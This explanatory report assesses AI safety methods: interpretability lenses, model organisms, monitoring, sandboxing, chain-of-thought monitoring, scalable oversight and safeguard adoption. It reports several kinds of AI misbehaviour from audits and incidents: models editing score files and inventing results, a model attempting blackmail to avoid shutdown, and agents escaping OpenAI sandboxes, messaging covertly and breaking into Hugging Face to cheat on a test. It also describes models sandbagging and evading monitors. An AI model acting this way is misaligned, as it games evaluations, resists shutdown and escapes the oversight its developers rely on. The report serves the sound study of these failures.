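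The 2025 Singapore Consensus said that mechanistic techniques "uniquely allow" researchers to assess a model's internal cognition, while the 2026 edition called it unclear how much "unique, practical value" they offer. Both statements can be true, because an investigator may reach the same conclusion without examining the model's internals. The change is also smaller than it looks, since the 2025 edition already listed beating black-box baselines as a goal. The clear change is that some developers now use these techniques to supplement their alignment evaluations of frontier models, so the doubts apply to a current practice.

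Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six scenarios from Anthropic's audits. These are illustrations rather than a contest with black-box methods, but four of them allow a rough comparison:

| What the model did | Words in the reading | What its written record contained |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, ignored them and reported invented ones | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | The invented results, but no reason for them |
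| Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and made one up | "panic", then "fake" | Signs of deception, but only later |
| Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's score and edited the score file | "manipulation", "realistic" | The edit |
| Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and did not mention it | "hiding", "secret" | A mismatch between the tool's output and the value used |

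In the three Opus 4.6 cases, a careful reader of the whole record could have found the problem without the lens, though the lens could still save time by showing which part of a long transcript to read. The lens added more in the Opus 4.5 case, where it suggested that the model had taken the search results for an attempt to manipulate it. Asking the model might have produced the same explanation.

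The lens helped most when the researchers used it to change a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71 per cent of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, so a reader could usually have seen this belief without the lens. After the researchers removed the internal representations of "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180.

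None of the 180 original transcripts contained attempted blackmail, so the internal method exposed a tendency that reading them would have missed. The altered model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, mostly on ethical grounds, and the 7 per cent rate does not describe the model that customers use. A more realistic scenario might also have exposed the tendency without changing the model. An auditor choosing between the two methods would need to know which finds more problems for the same effort.

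Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to the commentary that Anthropic commissioned. His team replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. This is good evidence that the lens detects something real, because a competitor's researchers got the same results on a different company's model. Nanda expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)", for example in suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during audits. His assessment supports the 2026 contributors' caution. The technique works in tests on more than one developer's models, but its advantage over simpler methods is still uncertain and it gives no upper limit on the chance of bad behaviour.

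### Models with a known flaw

If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, the model may have no flaws or the method may have missed them. To find out whether a method works, researchers can test it on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given known flaws. The 2025 Singapore Consensus described models with a hidden "backdoor" that makes them misbehave only when they see a particular trigger. Outsiders could use such models to check whether a company's safety methods work. The 2025 edition also cited a survey that found too little research of this kind. Researchers still use model organisms, although the 2026 edition dropped the separate entry on them.

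Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat at programming. The model first learned from documents describing ways to cheat. It then practised on coding tasks, where it began to cheat and to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. Finally, safety training corrected its behaviour in ordinary chats but not in longer coding tasks.

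Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a version from each of these three stages and to a comparison model without the flawed training. They made each answer begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the ten strongest in the reading. Such words appeared often in the readings from all three versions and essentially never in those from the comparison model. One request was for a program to check credit card numbers, and nothing in it suggested deceit.

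The lens therefore detected a difference that was invisible in the requests. But the suspicious words were already common in the version that had been trained on text about cheating and had not yet practised it. The result might have been an early warning, or it might have reflected only how much text about cheating the model was trained on. An auditor who took it as proof of bad intentions could wrongly judge a harmless model to be dangerous. The researchers also knew the flaw when they chose which words to count. The signal was absent from requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only everyday questions would have missed it.

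Although natural flaws may be harder to find than implanted ones, model organisms are among the few ways to measure how often a safety method misses a problem or raises a false alarm. Without them, a developer has little idea what its method overlooked.

### Goals and personas

Verification would be easier if researchers knew what a model was trying to achieve. The 2025 edition listed the study of goals under interpretability, though it noted that researchers can't inspect goals directly. The 2026 edition instead has an entry on the cognitive science of AI models, which covers behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people. Some researchers start from the task a model learned in training. For example, a model that has learned to predict likely text may struggle when the right answer is an unlikely string of words.

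Others study personas, the characters that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. If a persona is coherent, a model that is honest in tests should also be honest in situations nobody has tested. If the persona is only a loose collection of habits, the model's honesty about medical questions may reveal little about what it would do when facing shutdown. The 2026 contributors think this research is unlikely to be enough for very strong assurances and are unsure whether it will ever mature enough for verification.

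Gurnee and colleagues found signs of a persona inside the model. After the later stages of training, reactions typical of an assistant, such as concern for safety, appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the user's message. When the model played another character, the word "fictional" appeared. When the researchers wrote the start of an answer that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared in the reading, but the model continued the answer without objecting. An auditor who saw only the reading might have expected it to resist.

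The researchers also tried to strengthen the model's principles. They trained it to state ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour during the task itself. That behaviour improved anyway, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared. This is promising for developers, but it could make auditing harder. If such training becomes common, "honest" may appear in the readings of most models, and finding it will reveal less about any one model's behaviour.

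## Control after deployment: common monitoring, unproven oversight of stronger systems

Developers can't yet prove that a frontier model will behave well, so they monitor it while it runs and step in when it misbehaves. The Singapore Consensus calls all such work "control", in the broad engineering sense. The term includes a filter on a chatbot's answers, a log of an agent's actions, a chip that reports what it is running, and a person who can switch a system off. Many AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for defences against a model that works against its developers.

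The Singapore Consensus divides methods for controlling AI after deployment into two groups. "Conventional" tools apply to many kinds of AI system and often come from cybersecurity or content moderation. The other methods are for highly capable systems that may try to undermine the people controlling them. Many of the conventional tools are already in products, while most of the others are still proposals.

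The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble controlling highly capable systems. Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, holds that to guarantee safety, a controller generally must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If a system can fail in ten ways that each need a different response, and its operators have only four responses, at least six of those failures will have no correct response. Simple safeguards can still work for narrow purposes. A filter that allows only listed internet addresses needs just two responses, allow and block, because blocking is right for every unlisted address. But a supervisor who has to judge everything a capable agent does may need to understand about as much as the agent.

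### Conventional tools and their obstacles

Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring and intervention tools as "nearly ubiquitous" among frontier systems, with varying rigour. Some monitors may therefore catch very little. Some tools still need better science, while others mainly need engineers to build them and companies to install them.

A filter is usually a small model that scores how dangerous a text is. An input filter scores the user's request before the main model answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. If the score is above a set level, the system blocks the text. The main obstacle is scientific, because filters are still vulnerable to people who try to defeat them. In 2025 the contributors asked for monitors that were effective and efficient. In 2026 they dropped the request for efficiency and asked for monitors that stay reliable when someone tries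 to evade them.

User monitoring looks for patterns across a person's use of a system, which a filter that checks one message at a time would miss. It is difficult partly because serious offenders are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning a serious crime, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is a criminal. If the monitor flagged only 0.01 per cent of innocent users, nearly half of all flagged users would be criminals.

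Both editions of the Singapore Consensus call for a low rate of false alarms. Some of the people flagged by mistake will be researchers testing the safeguards, and blocking them makes the system less safe. User monitoring has had successes. For example, Anthropic reported detecting and blocking an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. But a company can count only the attempts it notices, so such reports don't show what share of attempts it catches.

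Logging is mostly an engineering problem. A useful log records what an agent received, which tools it used and what happened, so that investigators can reconstruct its actions. It should also reveal any later changes to its entries, for example by giving each entry a code calculated from the one before it, so that altering an entry makes the next code no longer match. These techniques come from ordinary computer security, but a log of users' requests contains private information and must itself be protected.

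Human override means a person approves an AI system's decisions or replaces them. The 2025 contributors saw balancing efficiency with safety as the main obstacle. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and a person considers each for 20 seconds, the checks take more than three hours. The 2026 companion report on agents cites warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, that people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. Better software can help, but human attention also limits how many actions people can review. Reserving approval for risky or irreversible actions saves attention, provided the system can tell which actions those are.

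Switching off an AI system can be difficult. A service running on many computers can't be shut down from a single point, and software that is driving a car can't just stop on a motorway, so another system has to take over. The 2025 Singapore Consensus treats these as problems of implementation and integration, and a system that resists being switched off as a separate, scientific problem. An agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone stops it, so it may have a reason to interfere. Researchers use "corrigibility" for a system's willingness to let authorised people correct it or shut it down, and they don't know how to guarantee it. The 2026 main report has no separate entry on off-switches or corrigibility, though its companion covers ways to stop agents.

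### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computer chips, could let outsiders check information that they now have to take on trust. These tools can report who is running what, where and how much. In one design, the chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the job it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. Two rival countries could use such statements to check that neither had trained a model with more computing power than a treaty allowed, without showing each other the model. The 2025 edition also describes mechanisms that block a job unless the user has permission to run it.

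Both editions present the remaining work as engineering (making the mechanisms efficient) and integration (getting them into data centres). This may be too optimistic. The 2026 edition's claim holds only "given trusted hardware", so rivals would have to trust the chip's maker and be sure that nobody had altered the chip. Even a perfectly reliable record of how much computing was used would not show whether the resulting model was safe. The technology could therefore help enforce a limit on computing power long before anyone knew what the limit should be.

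### Tracing AI content and models

Some monitoring begins once the developer no longer controls an AI system's output or the model itself. The 2026 edition counts this monitoring as societal resilience. Developers can trace content by attaching a label that identifies its source, training a classifier to recognise AI-generated material, or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a computer can detect.

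One kind of text watermark uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the favoured words. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 of them by chance, and the probability of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

People can remove watermarks and labels, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a person made something. The contributors compare the marks to fingerprints, which are still useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them. In 2025 they asked for more reliable methods and wider integration into products. In 2026 they judged the largest barrier to be "simply standardization and integration into applications".

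Researchers can trace a model by building identifying marks into its parameters or behaviour, or by comparing it with other models to work out which one it came from. They still need to find out how well the marks survive further training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further before passing them on.

### Containment and the Hugging Face incident

Developers can also limit what an AI system can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with few connections to anything else. In 2025 the contributors' entry on containment described it as a growing challenge. The 2026 main report defines sandboxing in one sentence in its chapter on development and states no particular obstacle to it. The companion report describes isolation methods that several companies already use. A reader in July 2026 could reasonably have concluded that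 containment was one of the more mature parts of AI safety.

That same month, AI agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model of similar scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. The sandboxes were meant to have no internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal service that was online. The agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used the service to leave messages for one another. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

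The proof about the gate in the previous section assumed that the agent had no other way to connect, but at OpenAI the internal service provided one. A sandbox is only as isolated as the services it connects to, and an agent that is good at finding security flaws can get out through a service set up for engineers' convenience.

OpenAI's monitoring did raise alarms, as its two accounts show:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
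|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
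| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came about a week too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Better detection would have helped, and so would a rule requiring staff to stop a test when agents leave their permitted area. The incident is a good example of what "varying levels of rigor" can mean, because OpenAI had monitors and someone looked at the alerts, but the monitoring still didn't protect Hugging Face.

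Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the June decision to let the test continue.

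OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement after the event, and detection in June did not lead anyone to stop the agents. Removing safeguards helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model, but it also makes them depend more on the sandbox to contain it.

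The research model was never meant for release, so developers need to control more than the models they deploy. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this need better than they anticipated the weakness of sandboxes. They warned that some of the most consequential uses of AI happen inside companies, where outside authorities know little about them.

A stronger sandbox would have dealt with only part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. Many had obtained the right answer by cheating but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon a task might have reduced their attempts to get past the sandbox.

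OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation. It said in a later update that a significant number of tasks involving its new Astra models were still paused until it could move them to the safer environments. A leading developer therefore lacked the containment it now considers necessary, and needed time to build it. By the three questions about maturity, sandboxing is in routine use but failed to contain a frontier system.

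### Reading a model's reasoning

The agents wrote down much of what they were doing. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and kept reasoning about the goal. OpenAI later searched the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had been increasing during training. This evidence was available before the break-in, but OpenAI tuned its search with hindsight, so the result probably overstates what a monitor would have caught in May.

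In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI model usually reads the first model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and alerts the developer to signs of a harmful plan, sometimes before the first model acts. The written reasoning does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In one experiment that both editions mention, models chose an answer because of a hint they should not have used, such as a pattern in which "B" was always correct, and then gave a logical argument as their reason.

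The 2026 contributors give no reason for moving this topic from verification to control, but the move makes sense. Unfaithful reasoning can't be used to verify that a model is safe, because it may leave out the real reason for an answer, but a monitor that reads it is still useful if it catches some harmful plans. The change also fits how developers use chains of thought, and the 2025 chapter on control already listed them among the things to monitor.

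Developers can ruin this kind of monitor by training a model to satisfy it. The model that wrote "let's hack" learned to disguise its plans after such training. If cheating raises the task score, a model scores higher by hiding it than by stopping, so the training can remove the signs of cheating faster than the cheating itself. The 2026 contributors describe this as a general challenge for monitoring, because any monitor becomes less reliable once a model has learned to produce output that passes it.

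In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". According to the system card, as quoted in the essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

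OpenAI gives several reasons to interpret the evidence of evasion cautiously. It comes largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be greatest on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

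That last result is hard to interpret if the flags depend partly on the model's reasoning. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80, while the newer model gets 40 flags. If the monitor still catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour, the newer model misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 40 per cent, the newer model misbehaved 100 times and has not improved. Other OpenAI tests suggest Astra is better behaved, but a fall in flags is weaker evidence of this when the monitor may be getting worse.

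There had been some warning of the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. That is one essay's forecast, but OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

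Changes in model design could speed up the decline. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the idea further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a company that gives up some efficiency to keep reasoning readable could fall behind a company that doesn't.

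OpenAI is relying more heavily on monitoring. It now monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external uses of Astra that involve tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The 2026 contributors describe monitoring tools as simple to implement, which may be true of the software, but running them can still take a lot of compute.

### Overseeing systems stronger than the overseer

Even readable reasoning is little help if nobody can judge whether it is right. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways for people and weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. One approach is to give the weaker system more time or computing power to check the stronger one's work.

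Another approach is debate. Two strong AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker system decides which is right. If one debater claims that a 300-page contract has no penalty clause, the other can point to the clause on page 212, so the judge needn't read the whole contract. This works only if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it, and if the judge can recognise when a falsehood has been exposed. It can fail when both debaters overlook the same mistake, or when a false argument is more persuasive than the true one.

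Oversight could also work as a chain, in which a person supervises a small model, the small model supervises a larger one, and so on. Each supervisor is then closer in capability to the model it supervises, but every step has to succeed. Suppose supervising the strongest model directly would succeed half the time, while each of three smaller steps would succeed 85 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chain succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). With five steps that each succeed 88 per cent of the time, that falls to about 53 per cent, so adding steps eventually stops helping.

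In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often chains of oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, would succeed when the stronger system led by 400 points on a chess-style rating scale. The estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. These rates would be far too low for supervising a system that could do serious harm.

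The 2026 Singapore Consensus is less positive about this research than the 2025 edition, which called it "promising" to combine several oversight strategies and estimate their joint chance of success. The 2026 edition keeps the idea but no longer calls it promising. It also identifies a basic gap: nobody has verified that the AI systems doing the overseeing are themselves aligned.

The Singapore Consensus warns that research on scalable oversight may help companies build systems that people can't monitor reliably, even if the researchers want only to make AI safer. If people can reliably judge a model's work on a harder task, its developer can use those judgements to train a more capable model. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for justifying work on safety grounds when it has no net safety benefit.

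The natural reply to this warning is that developers need better oversight anyway. The Consensus doesn't present this as a rebuttal, but it supports the reply by reporting that AI companies already use AI systems to automate safety evaluation and oversight. If safety researchers avoided this work, companies would probably continue with less knowledge of how their AI overseers fail. But the reply justifies some projects better than others. Measuring how often an AI overseer misses sabotage helps a company decide when not to trust it, whereas a more efficient way to grade difficult work may do more to speed up training. A funder could act on both the warning and the reply by favouring research that finds the limits of oversight.

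### Guardrails without goals

Another proposal is to supervise agents with a non-agentic AI system, which makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals in the world, instead of with another agent. Whenever an agent proposed an action, this guardrail would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if the probability was too high. The best-known version is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2025. Because the guardrail would have no goals of its own, it should be less likely than another agent to help the supervised agent escape oversight.

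The guardrail's risk estimates would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule. If each action has a 0.5 per cent chance, the guardrail will let through about 50 violations a day. To limit the agent to an average of one violation in 100 days, the guardrail would have to allow only actions whose risk averages one in a million. It would also need a good enough model of the world to predict what a very capable agent's actions would cause. The world models in proposals for guaranteed safety face the same difficulty.

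Bengio and colleagues write that certain versions of the guardrail "could guarantee" the detection of unsafe actions, with numerical limits on the error. They support this by citing the 2025 proposal, which has Bengio as first author, and report no test of such a guardrail on a frontier agent.

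## Methods that exist but are not used

Bengio and colleagues say developers already had methods that would probably have prevented some of the past year's AI incidents. If they are right, part of the problem is that developers don't routinely use the methods they have, and funding only better methods won't solve it.

### Incidents that developers could have prevented

The Singapore Consensus claims three times, with varying confidence, that known methods could have prevented or mitigated AI incidents. Its chapter on development says that some incidents since the first meeting "likely could have been prevented" by prompting (giving the model written instructions), fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring. Its conclusion adds that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. The executive summary changes "some" to "many" and omits "likely".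 The development chapter's version is the safest to rely on, because the paper doesn't list the incidents or match them with the methods that would have stopped them.

The Singapore Consensus refers readers to its chapter on risk assessment, which describes automated cyberattacks, sexual images of people made without their consent, and suicides in which chatbots had sometimes supported users' harmful beliefs. Elsewhere it mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's "entire codebase" in July 2025, though the headline of the Fortune article it cites has the word "database".

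The claim fits some of these cases better than others. Denying the agent permission to delete live data, an ordinary computer security measure, would probably have prevented the deletion. The suicides are harder to judge because nobody can show that a less agreeable chatbot would have changed what a particular person did. Developers did have reason to know about the problem, since the contributors cite 2023 research on flattery in chatbots. Safeguards against cyberattacks may slow a determined attacker without stopping the attack.

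The best evidence concerns sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released four months apart. OpenAI launched the first, DALL-E 2, in April 2022 and ran it on its own servers. The company reported filtering explicit pictures out of the training data, blocking requests for explicit content or celebrities, checking finished images and suspending suspicious users. Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of nobody who used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

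In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Its training data included pornography and child abuse images, and users could easily switch off its filter. Modified versions became effective tools for making sexual images of real people. The main US hotline for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although these include other material, such as guides to grooming children.

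The comparison is good evidence that developers' choices matter, but it can't show how much each choice contributed, because the companies differed in several safeguards at once and only one released its model's weights. Users also trained Stable Diffusion further on explicit images, so cleaner training data might have slowed the abuse without preventing it. The paper also isn't independent of the Singapore Consensus, since Casper helped lead the writing of both.

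The claim is most convincing for companies that run image tools on their own servers, because those that lacked effective safeguards could have done what their competitors already did. Bengio and colleagues write that most closed models from reputable developers refuse requests for such images, and they blame part of the recent rise on commercial providers without effective safeguards.

### Why child-safety methods count as mature

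Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Yet they call the science of preventing this abuse "comparatively mature" and see the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and the ease with which people can remove safeguards.

Child abuse images have no legitimate use in a commercial model, so developers can agree on what to remove and lose no advantage by sharing their filters. By comparison, a developer who filters out biology texts to guard against biological weapons also loses useful knowledge.

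Adult pornography is a harder case because it is legal in many countries. A model trained on both it and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two, so removing only illegal images from the training data may not be enough. But a developer who removes all explicit images gives up something that some customers want, which makes it harder to agree on a common standard.

Tools for detecting AI-made images need standards for another reason. A watermark or label is useful only if websites check for it and keep it when they copy the file. If 20 generators used 20 different marks, ten large websites would need 200 arrangements to recognise them all. With one common mark, each generator and website would adopt it once, for a total of 30 changes. The work is mostly organisational, and no company can do it alone.

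Making safeguards hard to remove is still an unsolved research problem, as the experiments on unlearning showed. "Comparatively mature" is therefore a fair description of the methods for models that companies run themselves, but it overstates the maturity of those for open-weight models.

### Where a nudity filter stalls

The history of nudity filters shows how a working method can fail to reach the people it should protect. Researchers train a classifier on pictures that people have labelled explicit or harmless, and it then screens new pictures much as an output filter screens text. OpenAI ran such a filter on its own servers, so DALL-E 2's users could try to fool it but couldn't remove it.

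Stability AI included a filter with Stable Diffusion too, but it ran on the user's computer, so anyone could remove it. Misuse became easier in September 2022, when a method called DreamBooth let users teach a model what a particular person looked like from three to five photographs. Programmers built simple interfaces, and dozens of apps now let people without technical skill make such images within minutes. The makers of these apps have no reason to put the filter back.

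The filter could still recognise nudity, but it protected nobody once users controlled it. A developer has to build the safeguard into the model before releasing its weights.

Kamachee and colleagues also point out that websites that distribute modified models could remove those designed for sexual abuse. Civitai, the best known of these sites for explicit content, says its users trained 446,000 small add-ons for AI models in 2024. Because many modified models pass through a few sites, a policy change at one could affect a large share of the supply.

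The same pattern is now appearing with video. In October 2025, the researchers counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models came up in online searches. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 40 per cent of the results in three explicit Reddit forums, compared with 16 per cent in three general ones. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of explicit videos and 91 per cent of the others. These counts are a rough guide to abuse, since much explicit content doesn't show real people. But they suggest that a few developers could make a large difference by adopting safeguards before release.

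### Escalation, audits and incentives

Even a safeguard that stays in place needs people to act on its warnings. Bengio and colleagues write that most safety failures stem partly from how organisations identify and handle risks, though they give no count. Two incidents at OpenAI fit this description. The company released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite expert testers' doubts, and it let a test of AI agents continue after a security alert about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

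An escalation procedure specifies in advance who must be told about a warning, how soon, and who can stop the work. For example, a company could require staff to pause a test at any sign of an agent leaving its permitted area, until someone outside the team has investigated. This requires no new science, but managers must accept that some delays will turn out to be unnecessary.

Outside auditors could check whether such procedures work. An organisational audit examines whether a company would still catch a danger if an employee made a mistake, an insider worked against it or equipment failed. Aviation and nuclear power have long used these audits, but Bengio and colleagues report that they are not common in AI. Secrecy is one obstacle. SCAI noted in 2025 that outsiders can assess a company's risk management only as far as the company reveals it. Some companies have also revised their safety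 frameworks after their models crossed the old risk thresholds, so an auditor needs to know the earlier rules as well as the current ones.

Companies may also have too little reason to use a method that works. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and removes a 5 per cent chance of an incident that would do $50 million of harm. It prevents $2.5 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if the company would pay only $1 million of the damage, the test saves it $50,000 on average, which is less than the test costs. The company gains from testing only if its share of the damage is more than $4 million. This is one way to understand the contributors' remark that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid some incidents.

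Developers have a stronger incentive to adopt safeguards when the people harmed are also their customers. Businesses don't want agents that delete their files, and Bengio and colleagues call concerns about safety and risk a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI, so companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to make them safer. But a girl whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake of her isn't the app's customer and can't take her business elsewhere. Without regulation or legal liability, developers will probably adopt safeguards for business agents sooner than safeguards against image abuse.

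### Why societal resilience became a fourth area

The 2025 edition from SCAI gave research on societal resilience only one paragraph. Bengio and colleagues later gave it more prominence because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Some prevention methods had failed because they were immature, and others because companies had not adopted them.

The main problem with open-weight models is that safety methods for them are immature. On common benchmarks, these models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a developer blocks a dangerous ability in a closed model, people may be able to download an open-weight model with the same ability and no effective block within a year. The block still gives governments and companies time to prepare.

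In cybersecurity, they could use that time to repair software. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. A team that used to receive 10 reports a month would now receive more than 110, and could easily fall behind on repairs. For biological weapons, preparation includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker from obtaining the material no matter which model gave the advice.

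Other methods exist but are not widely used. For example, many websites have a text file called robots.txt that lists the parts of the site automated visitors should stay out of, but some popular AI agents ignore it. The Singapore Consensus also describes gaps between what is possible and what people have put in place for responding to incidents and tracking how AI spreads.

Some resilience work would be necessary even if developers used every good method, because nobody can foresee every incident. But resilience also shifts the burden from developers to everyone else. If a company releases an image model without filtering its training data, schools, police and victims have to deal with the results. A government that pays to help them without requiring filtering is partly subsidising the company's decision not to filter.

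### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report on agents deals with adoption more directly because it describes what companies already do. It draws on developers' documents, research papers and official guidance from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and groups the results under ten principles.

The table gives an example tool for each principle and one difficulty that could limit the tool's use, though the contributors discuss several difficulties under most principles.

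| Principle | What it requires | Example of a tool in use | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs | OpenAI's Codex agents work in isolated environments with network access off by default | Developers cannot enforce limits on open-source agents that other people run |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and for whom | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests | Some agents exist too briefly for lasting credentials |
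| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did | Alibaba Cloud logs changes to agents' credentials | Records must stay coherent across several agents and companies |
| Validated deployment | Tests before release match the agent's independence and setting | Anthropic's Petri uses one AI agent to test another in simulated settings | Fixed tests miss much of what happens when agents interact |
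| Adversarial resilience | An agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scans agents and their connections for weaknesses | Attackers can tamper with the outside tools an agent uses |
| Multi-agent stability | Failures do not spread or grow as agents interact | Anthropic limits how many agents can run in one session and how far they can delegate | Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together |
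| Runtime assurance | A running agent still behaves as it did when approved | Tencent Cloud isolates each session and clears its memory afterwards | Some agents keep changing as they learn from experience |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions | Anthropic's Claude Code lets users redirect an agent during a task | Some actions cannot be undone |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted | OpenTelemetry offers a common format for recording agents' steps | Written reasoning may not give the real reason |
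| Human oversight | People make the decisions that carry the most risk | OpenAI's Operator asks before taking actions with real-world effects | People who see too many requests may approve them without thinking |

When several organisations use or recommend the same practice, the contributors treat this as a sign of convergence. This is useful evidence that the practice is being adopted, but weak evidence that it works, because companies can copy a poor safeguard as easily as a good one. Much of the information also comes from companies describing their own products. The contributors call their findings exploratory. They also exclude the important danger of an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it but pursues harmful goals.

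The Singapore Consensus does not grade the maturity of each principle, but it finds that regulators and developers agree most strongly on the measures for designing an agent, which are least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. These come largely from ordinary computer security, so developers can adapt tools they already have. The Consensus also calls legibility one of the best-established requirements, meaning that regulators agree on the goal, but methods for explaining an agent's decisions are still limited.

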